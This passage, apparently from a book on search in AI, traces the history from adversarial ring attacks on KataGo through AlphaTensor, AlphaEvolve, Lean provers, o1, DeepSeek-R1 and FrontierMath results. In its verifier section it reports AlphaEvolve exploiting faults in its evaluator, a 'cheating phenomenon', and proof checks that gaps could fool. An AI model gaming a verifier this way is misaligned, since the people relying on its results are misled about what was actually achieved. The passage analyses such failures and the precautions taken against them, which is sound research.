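KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested stronger defences. They trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo, which had practised on more ring positions. They also trained another copy of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker.

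| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Free gift of stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computing as the copy of KataGo it beat.

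Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks still beat it. They therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which every opponent shares the program's blind spots.

The defences stopped attacks KataGo had trained against, and more search made the remaining ones harder to carry out. But each new version of the ring still worked against the program, although people see little difference between the versions and can easily tell a novice how to defend.

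### Chess fortresses

In chess, a fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side can't break, however many extra pieces it has. Suppose White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board, and Black has only a king. Shannon's formula would put White four points ahead, but the game is a draw if the bishop can't control the corner where the pawn would promote and Black's king gets there first.

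A tablebase settles this example, but larger fortresses have too many pieces for one. An engine may then keep evaluating the position as winning for White, who still has the extra pieces and can shuffle them safely. The fifty-move rule will eventually make the game a draw, but that can take 100 plies, which is often too far ahead for the search to reach. A person can sometimes see without calculation that the position is a draw, because no pawn can move and no piece can get in.

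Fortresses are an old example of what human experts can contribute, and Edwards's remark about fixed structures fits them. But his remark is one player's experience and doesn't show how often modern engines misjudge fortresses. A suspected fortress is at least easy to check. If the engine plays on for 30 moves and its score stays high while nothing changes, there is good reason to doubt the score.

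### Checking moves and testing in advance

People are much better at finding a program's faults through testing than at improving its moves during a game. Someone helping the program during a game has to recognise an error in whatever position comes up, and most of the time there isn't one. A tester can choose the positions and lose a thousand games without consequence, and needs to find only one repeatable failure. The result of the game shows whether the attack worked, so the tester doesn't have to be the stronger player.

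Testing also happens before the program is in use, so the program's speed is no obstacle, and a fast program can even play more test games. But the KataGo tests depended on a machine to find the weakness. Training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Pelrine needed the attacker's games before he could copy its strategy.

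The researchers also had unusually good test conditions, with a fixed copy of the program to practise against and rules that left no doubt about who had won. Even then, finding the fault didn't mean anyone could repair it. Almost a year and a half after the developer's first fix, a new ring attack was still winning more than half its games.

However, a human partner who knows about a program's fault can be useful again. A novice who has learned to watch for rings could warn KataGo's operator about a danger that the program may miss even after an hour of search. The novice would have to learn separately to spot the gift attack, and would not know to look for weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

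## 2022 to 2026: search applied to algorithms and mathematical proofs

Some problems in computing and mathematics have answers as easy to check as the result of a Go game. A computer can test whether a program sorts a list correctly or whether each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. From 2022 onward, researchers turned such problems into games, and their programs found some algorithms and proofs that experts had missed.

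To search for an algorithm or a proof, someone has to define the states, the moves and a score. A state might be a half-written program, a move might add one instruction, and the score might be the finished program's speed, if it gives the right answers. There is usually no opponent. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver needed similar definitions, but it chose its steps from a handmade table, whereas the newer programs learned where to search.

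### AlphaTensor and the multiplication game

DeepMind introduced AlphaTensor, a system based on AlphaZero, in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Matrices are tables of numbers, and neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying them. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications of individual numbers.

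A smaller problem shows how the game works. A complex number a + bi has a real part a and an imaginary part b, and i² = −1. The product of a + bi and c + di has the real part ac − bd and the imaginary part ad + bc, which takes four multiplications. This table records how much of each product the answer needs:

| | Real part: c | Real part: d | Imaginary part: c | Imaginary part: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
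| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

These eight numbers form a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers. On each move, the program chooses one multiplication and decides how much of the result to add to each part of the answer. It then subtracts that contribution from the tensor. When every entry is zero, the chosen multiplications add up to exactly the right answer. The program loses one point per move, so it scores higher by finding a faster method, one that uses fewer multiplications.

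The ordinary method removes one entry at a time and takes four moves, but three are enough:

| Move | Multiplication | Added to real part | Added to imaginary part | Nonzero entries left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a + b)(c + d) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | ac | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | bd | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first move leaves as many nonzero entries as before, so a program that only counted them would register no progress. The missionaries and cannibals puzzle posed the same difficulty for the General Problem Solver. AlphaTensor's network learned a better measure, an estimate of how many moves remain.

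*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the tensor for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices measures 4 × 4 × 4. The ordinary method needs eight multiplications, and in 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found one that needs seven. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the ordinary method needs 64 multiplications, but treating each matrix as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks and applying Strassen's method twice reduces this to 7 × 7 = 49.

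The 4-by-4 game is far too big to search completely. A move consists of 48 numbers, and if each number can take five values, every position has 5^48 (about 4 × 10^33) possible moves. AlphaTensor's tree search therefore explored a sample of moves generated by its neural network. Even for 3-by-3 matrices, nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications.

AlphaTensor cut the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is useful in some areas of computing. In ordinary arithmetic, the best known count was still Strassen's 49. Anyone can confirm such results by multiplying out the terms, without knowing how the program found them.

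In 2023 DeepMind used a similar program, AlphaDev, to write short sorting routines in a processor's basic instructions. Each move added an instruction, and the score depended on correct output and speed. AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five with 42 instead of 46. Programmers added its routines to a widely used C++ library. The new routines sorted very short lists up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 items only about 1.7% faster.

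### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a game designed for one kind of problem. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a more general system, also from DeepMind, which uses language models to rewrite programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

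1. Pick a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Give them to a language model with their scores, and ask for a change that might improve the first one.
3. Make the change and run the new program through the evaluator.
4. Store the new program and its scores in the database, where better programs have a better chance of selection.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator can start with easy tests and drop weak candidates before running tests that need more compute. The system used a fast language model to produce many ideas and a slower, more capable one to produce occasional better ideas. It can change hundreds of lines of code using a few thousand language model samples, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, changed 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples.

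Searching for a program that generates a mathematical object can work better than searching for the object directly. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a puzzle about joining 50 points by as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a four-sided loop. An ordinary search would add and remove single lines. A search among short programs tends to avoid mediocre arrangements, because most of them have no short description, while the best solution is so symmetrical that a short program can generate it.

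Georgiev and colleagues usually went further and evolved programs that search for a good object. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best object it finds. Generating a program with a language model is slow, but the program can then test millions of objects using little compute.

AlphaEvolve broke Strassen's 4-by-4 record in much the same way. It started with a simple program that gradually adjusts the numbers in a proposed method to reduce the error, whereas AlphaTensor had chosen the multiplications one by one. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made a series of 15 changes to the program, rewriting the adjustment procedure, the starting values and the measure of error, among other parts. The improved program found a method with 48 multiplications, which uses complex numbers but also gives exact answers for real matrices.

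A poster in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* calculated that removing one multiplication in 49 saves 2%. The saving grows if a program splits a large matrix into blocks and then splits the blocks again. A 1,024-by-1,024 matrix allows five rounds of splitting, and (48/49)^5 is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications. Extra additions could easily cancel the saving on a real computer. The record also covers only methods that work on blocks, whose order of multiplication matters. For single numbers, a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications.

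### How this differs from tree search

AlphaEvolve's database resembles a game tree because every program in it descends from an earlier one. But AlphaEvolve scores each complete program by running it and doesn't raise that score if the program's descendants do well, whereas Monte Carlo tree search raises the value of every position that led to a win deeper in the tree. AlphaEvolve also has no list of legal moves, because the language model may change one number or replace the whole method.

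This approach can overlook a program that scores badly now but is two changes away from an excellent one. AlphaEvolve reduces the risk by keeping several separate populations of programs, so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs. But it has no guarantee comparable to that of UCT, whose values eventually converge to the correct ones if it explores enough.

### What AlphaEvolve found, and who else could do it

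Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found improvements for Google's computers, including a better way to schedule work in data centres and faster training for the language model behind AlphaEvolve.

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the particular problem. In one experiment, it had to find small sets of points with a certain geometric property, and its first sets were too large. The researchers told it what size was possible, without explaining how to reach it, and it eventually found sets of that size. They think AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new one.

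Other researchers have had success with free copies of the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used another, OpenEvolve, to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine of their crossings. To check a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, a computer tests 165 × 1,330 = 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns, which takes very little time.

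OpenEvolve found a valid grid with 116 ones. Mathematicians had already proved that more than 116 is impossible, so 116 is the maximum. Bhan and colleagues settled three of 44 open cases this way, for $15 to $30 a case. They also tried seven cases with known answers, and the program found the best possible grid in only four. This kind of search can therefore show what is possible, but its failure to find something better is weak evidence that nothing better exists.

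### Search that designs game-playing programs

In September 2026, Li, Schultz and colleagues brought the method back to games, using AlphaEvolve to write new versions of Monte Carlo tree search that could play many different games (*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*).

Li and colleagues split each game-playing program into general rules for searching, such as how to choose the next branch and combine results, and knowledge about one game, such as which moves look promising. If both parts change at once, a poor search rule can look good because it was paired with excellent knowledge. They therefore compared each new search rule with AlphaZero's rule, giving both the same knowledge, and measured how much of the gap between AlphaZero's score and a perfect score the new rule closed. If AlphaZero's rule averages 0.6 points a game out of a possible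 1 and the new rule averages 0.7, the new rule has closed 0.1 of the 0.4 gap, or 25%.

The researchers ran the whole process five times and compared the resulting algorithms with 15 established ones, at a twentieth of a second per move. The table shows how often the new algorithms ranked above AlphaZero's rule, on average:

| Type of game | Number of games | Share in which the new algorithm ranked higher |
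|---|---|---|
| Used during development | 50 | 65% |
| Other existing games | 19 | 62% |
| Games generated by computer | 360 | 70% |
| Games with trained neural networks | 17 | 53% |

The advantage carried over to games the system had never encountered, so it did not depend on tricks specific to the first 50. The advantage disappeared with neural networks, since 53% of 17 games is no better than chance. AlphaZero's rule may have been hard to beat there because it was designed for such networks.

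Specialised programs were far stronger. The new algorithms scored at most 7% against chess engines, even at entry-level settings, and at most 10% in 9-by-9 Go. Li and colleagues conclude that better search improves on the knowledge a program has but can't replace missing knowledge. Deep Blue's designers made a similar judgement when they concentrated on its evaluation function after losing in 1996.

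### A proof as a game

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step against fixed logical rules. In proof search, a position is a Lean proof state, which lists the facts available so far and the goals that still need proof. A move is a line or two of Lean code that changes this state.

Suppose you know that A is true and that at least one of B and C is true. You want to prove that either A and B are both true, or A and C are. A natural first step is to consider two cases:

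- In the first case B is true, so you choose to prove "A and B". You know both parts.
- In the second case C is true, so you choose to prove "A and C". Again you know both parts.

You have to complete both cases because you don't know which one holds, but within each case you need only one choice that works. If you try to prove "A and C" in the first case, you get stuck, but you can go back and choose "A and B" instead.

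Proof search resembles minimax. You need only one good step from each state, but a step that splits a goal into parts succeeds only if you can prove every part, as though an opponent chose which part to test you on. The Harmonic Team makes this comparison in *Aristotle* (2025), its report on the proof program of the same name. After choosing a promising step, the program works first on the part that looks hardest, because if that part fails, work on the others is wasted.

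Programs differ in how they judge a proof step that splits a goal. Suppose step X leaves two goals that seem to need 2 and 9 more steps, while step Y leaves two that seem to need 6 each. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program that judges a step only by its hardest remaining goal, so it ranks Y higher, with 6 against 9. The program in *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds the estimates together, so it would rank X higher, with 11 against 12. REAP's rule suits a program meant mainly to predict whether a proof will succeed, and LEVER's suits one that must limit the total number of steps.

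A chess program can list every legal move, but a proof step is a piece of text, so the number of possible steps is unlimited. REAP requests a few steps at a time from a language model and requests more as it revisits a state. The number of requests grows in proportion to a power of the number of visits. If that power is one half, for example, a state with 100 visits gets about ten times as many requests as a state with one.

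### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined this kind of search with AlphaZero's way of learning. For practice material, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean, often in several versions, producing about 80 million statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. A bad translation could still be useful, because it was a different problem with its own correct answer.

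For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. A language model wrote these variants, which included simpler cases, generalisations and related statements. For a problem about all whole numbers, one variant might cover only even numbers. By solving the easier variants, the network learned techniques that helped with harder ones and eventually with the original problem. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned a game before it played a match, AlphaProof kept learning while it worked on a single problem.

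The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of that year's problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold.

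The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours to solve all six problems. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others, which is eight times as long as the contestants had in total. People had also already translated the problems into Lean for them. AlphaProof could search and check an enormous number of proof steps in three days, but it was still slower than a talented teenager in the time it took to finish, although most talented teenagers can't solve these problems at all.

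### Aristotle and the provers of 2026

In 2025 Aristotle solved five of the six Olympiad problems, which would have earned a human contestant a gold medal. It first writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, breaks it into lemmas (small intermediate results) and translates those into Lean. Then a tree search tries to prove them. If the main theorem is still unproven, Aristotle keeps the proven lemmas and writes new ones. It can also retrain its network on its own attempts before trying again.

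This division of labour catches mistakes. Aristotle's draft for the fourth problem treated a sequence that decreases at one point as one that always decreases. A tired examiner could easily miss this error. The faulty argument could not pass Lean's check, and Aristotle repaired it during translation.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold level in 2025, with ordinary-language proofs that human judges marked. ByteDance used Lean, but its program wrote whole proofs and revised them after Lean reported errors, instead of searching step by step. The contest results are therefore good evidence that automatic checking helps, but much weaker evidence that a program needs tree search.

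By 2026 a strong prover could easily solve most of PutnamBench, a collection of 672 competition problems for university students, according to Jain and colleagues. They ranked the problems by how much an earlier program had spent solving each one and tested LEVER on 80 that were hard but manageable. With a budget of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96.3%. A program that used the same language model in one long conversation solved 80.0%. LEVER also cost less on average, $0.95 against $1.44, because it worked on each goal in a short separate conversation instead of repeatedly rereading a long one.

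These percentages don't apply to the whole collection, because the 80 problems exclude the easiest ones and those that might take days. REAP's network is far smaller and solved only 21 of the 660 problems in its version of PutnamBench. It solved 79.9% of an easier set of 244 problems, and the whole test took about three hours on 32 graphics processors.

### When the verifier measures the wrong thing

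All these methods need a verifier. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't be used for work that requires manual experiments, because it has to score thousands of candidates automatically. Even in mathematics, a high score isn't always enough. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a general construction for one problem in three dimensions. A second AI system wrote a proof that the construction worked, and AlphaProof turned this into a Lean proof. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

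They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the verifier. Suppose you want a function that stays above zero between 0 and 1, and your verifier tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at all of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Testing more points makes the verifier harder to exploit but always leaves gaps, which only a proof or an exact calculation can close.

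A long search makes such faults much more dangerous. Suppose one program in 10,000 happens to exploit a fault. Someone who tries ten programs will probably miss it. A search that tries 20,000 has an 86% chance of finding it, and because the program that exploits the fault scores well, the search keeps that program and builds on it. As with Wiener's bottle factory, this can happen without the machine intending it.

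Making the verifier stricter can also make the search worse. If every invalid answer scores zero, a near miss scores the same as nonsense. Bhan and colleagues therefore had each program produce two grids. The first earned points only if it broke no rules, and lost a point if it broke any. The second could break some rules and still earn a little credit for breaking fewer than expected. This gave the search some guidance without letting an invalid grid count as a result.

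Proof programs take similar precautions. Lean's "sorry" command lets a writer leave a gap in a proof to fill later, and a careless verifier might accept a proof that still contains one. Jain and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the complete file passes Lean's check with no such gaps and no added assumptions. REAP replays the finished proof from the beginning, because some steps can postpone part of the work and make a proof look complete before it is.

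Measures of quality are easier to exploit than measures of correctness. LEVER can search for short proofs as well as proofs that take little computation, but Jain and colleagues warn that a single powerful command can produce a very short proof that explains nothing. A mathematician who asks for a short proof in the hope of gaining insight may therefore gain none.

Designing a good verifier can take much longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This is probably because many mathematical problems come with a formula to maximise, whereas in other fields people may learn what they left out only when the program exploits the omission.

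### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean's kernel is about as trustworthy as a verifier can be, but it checks only whether the proof establishes the statement in the file, not whether that statement is the one you meant. Li (2026) makes the general point in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that when a candidate passes a check, researchers are entitled to claim only that it meets the stated constraints.

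A false statement is the less serious mistake because it has no correct proof. Aristotle searches for disproofs as well as proofs, and it found four exercises in a textbook by Terence Tao that were false as written. Tao is a leading mathematician and the book was written for Lean, so this kind of mistake is easy to make.

A statement that is true but doesn't express the intended problem does more harm than a false one, because its proof passes. Suppose someone accidentally asks for a proof about every even prime number greater than 2. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and a program can prove it in a few lines. A useful test is to ask the program to prove the opposite conclusion from the same assumptions. If it proves both, the assumptions contradict each other. The test doesn't help if the assumptions are consistent but describe a problem other than the intended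 one.

This is why people translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand for both AlphaProof and Aristotle. Aristotle's developers did no other translation into Lean themselves, and this one took little work because a contest problem is a few lines long and uses standard definitions. A research theorem may depend on dozens of new definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means. Anyone who wants to rely on the proof has to read all of them, however quickly the program found the proof.

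## 2024 to 2026: language models that spend more computation on hard problems

AlphaEvolve and Aristotle use a language model inside a search that engineers designed to find algorithms or proofs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering questions on almost any subject. Whether systems like o1 can be said to have developed from game-playing search depends on which parts of that method they still use.

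### Three ways to spend more computation on one answer

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. The simplest way to spend more test-time compute is therefore to generate more tokens. In a long chain of reasoning, the model can try a step, detect that it fails and start again from an earlier point, because all the text it has generated remains available to it.

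The second way is to collect many separate answers and choose among them. Without a verifier, a program can choose by vote, returning the most common answer. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier model for mathematics, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of competition problems, but the gains level off before 100 samples. Voting can only find the model's most common answer, so more samples don't change the result once that answer is clearly ahead.

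The third way is explicit tree search, in which each branch is a possible next step in a solution, as in AlphaProof's search for Lean proofs.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so at least one attempt succeeds about 92% of the time. But on average only two or three of the 50 answers are right. If ten of the others make the same mistake, choosing the most common answer gives a wrong one.

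A perfect verifier would turn the 5% into 92%. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right answer and also one wrong answer in ten. The first answer it accepts is then right with probability

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.34

and making more attempts doesn't improve this figure. If the verifier accepted only one wrong answer in a hundred, the figure would be 0.84.

### What OpenAI reported about o1

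OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason productively. Accuracy on the AIME, an exam for strong American high school students, rose smoothly with more training and more computation per answer. The charts show computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation, as in the Hex experiments.

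| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | Vote among 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, did not use a long chain of reasoning. Voting raised its score by only four points, while a single answer from o1 scored 65 points higher. o1 also had extra training, so computation at the time of answering explains only part of that difference. When OpenAI collected 1,000 answers from o1 and ranked them with a learned scoring function, the score reached 93%.

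A programming contest shows more clearly how much a verifier matters. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit by running tests and applying a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 when submissions were chosen at random. When allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, which was above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could therefore already write programs good enough for gold, but the selection method didn't pick enough of them within the 50-submission limit.

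OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm for o1. *o1 a technical primer* argues that the model has no explicit search and that training improved an implicit search within its chain of reasoning. The argument is plausible, but it relies on hints in OpenAI's announcement and public remarks.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the tree search that failed

The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that learned largely from questions with checkable answers. The experimental version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, a rule scored them, and training made the better answers more likely.

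An answer's credit was its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Nobody has to mark individual steps. The Stanford slides show accuracy and answer length rising together during training, so the model learned to spend more computation because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer.

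DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Its researchers had the model tag its reasoning steps so that the search could choose between possible steps, guided by a value model. They hoped to train on the answers the search found and repeat the process.

One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. If a model chooses among 100,000 tokens, a sentence of 24 tokens has 10^120 possible versions, as many as Shannon's estimate of the lines of play in a game of chess. This count exaggerates the problem, because most of those sentences are nonsense that the model would never produce, but there is no ready list of the sensible ones as there is of legal moves in chess. The other obstacle was the value model. A search that relies on it at every step goes wrong wherever the value model scores a half-finished argument wrongly.

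The researchers concluded that tree search could improve answers if they already had a good value model. But they could not get AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and training to keep improving the model.

Where that team failed, *DeepSearch* (2025) reports success on a smaller scale, using tree search in the training of a model with 1.5 billion adjustable weights. The model averaged 62.95% on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size. Longer training without tree search took 5.7 times as much processor time. Tree search can therefore help to train a language model, at least a small one working on mathematics with checkable answers.

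### What carried over from the game programs

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A network trained on human text |
| Tasks | Games against itself | Questions collected beforehand |
| Reward | Result of the game | A rule that scores each answer |
| Search during training | A tree search before every move | 16 separate answers to each question |
| What training reinforces | Moves the search preferred | Answers that scored above average |

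Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes carried over from game-playing programs to language models, and so did spending more computation on harder problems. Deep Blue had spent its extra computation on forcing lines, which it followed further than quiet ones. A language model that writes 16 answers and learns from the best is also doing a kind of search, although it starts each attempt from the beginning instead of returning to a promising point in the middle.

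Self-play did not carry over from game programs to language models. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so it always plays at about the right level. A fixed question is useful for training only while the model sometimes gets it right and sometimes gets it wrong.

Ordinary arguments also lack the fixed rules of a game. Every line of play AlphaGo Zero examined was at least legal, but no code checks whether each sentence of an argument follows from the one before it. A language model can therefore make an invalid step and continue reasoning for pages.

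### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 with two harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it saves from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

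| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness. But keeping earlier work helped more than reasoning longer. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Extra effort can also save money over a whole game. The Standard run cost about $50,000 with no reasoning effort and $26,000 with maximum effort, perhaps because better plans need fewer turns.

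TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large gain. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that these results make Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

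Progress on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about as fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in late 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the hardest tier in one run, and eight in at least one of two runs. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the collection in between and reduced the tier to 43 problems. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. Even so, the tier no longer separates the best models.

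### What more money bought on open Erdős problems

FrontierMath problems have known answers. For a harder test, Epoch used questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each model one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none.

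Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various settings. The table combines all the attempts:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The whole effort cost over $220,000, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 cost of the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions.

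The real return on the later spending was probably lower. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so the software calculated its spending at an older model's rates, which were about half the true ones. Failed attempts in the official run actually cost $545 to $572 each, and Astra disproved problem 1 in that run for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom don't count this result in the official score because it broke the $300 limit, but it matters for estimating the value of extra search. By these figures, the first $37,000 or so paid for solutions to three problems, and the remaining $180,000 or more added solutions to only two others, along with repeat solutions of the first three.

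The two late successes may have had different causes. The solution to problem 548 cost less than a failed attempt in the official run, so a fresh start seems to have helped more than a longer attempt would have. The solution to problem 571 cost $617, more than the official run allowed for any attempt, so the larger budget may have been decisive. The settings also varied, and one success on each problem isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

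The results also show that the 5% example can be misleading. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and in none of 172 attempts on the others. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would almost certainly have been spread over ten or more problems. Repeated attempts help when the model sometimes finds the right idea. But the attempts are not independent in the way the formula assumes, and 50 of them may add very little on a problem that the model cannot solve.

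Part of each budget also goes to translating the argument into Lean. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to prove a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore fail the test even if its argument is correct.

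Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the number of solved problems had risen to 17 of 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of the new solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch gives no costs for these solutions, so we can't tell whether they came from a better model or a larger search. Either way, Astra's 172 failures were a poor guide to what AI systems could solve two months later.

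### How well language models play chess

For a long time, even the best reasoning models played chess badly, which may seem surprising if general reasoning grew out of game search. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in over 800 games. None beat a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. *LLM Chess* (2025) also found that many models struggled against a weak opponent, although reasoning models did clearly better than the rest.

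Newer models are much stronger. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, matched several against eight chess engines and estimated their ratings on the scale of the website Lichess:

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Queen, a specialised language model | 2,697 |
| Median international master | 2,560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
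| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |

Each model played only 32 games, so its rating could easily be off by 100 points, but that doesn't affect the main comparison. By the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 5% against the median grandmaster and Sol about 2%. In ordinary positions from human games, 13% of Sol's moves cut its expected win rate by at least 10%, which would mean about five such mistakes in a 40-move game. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test Astra.

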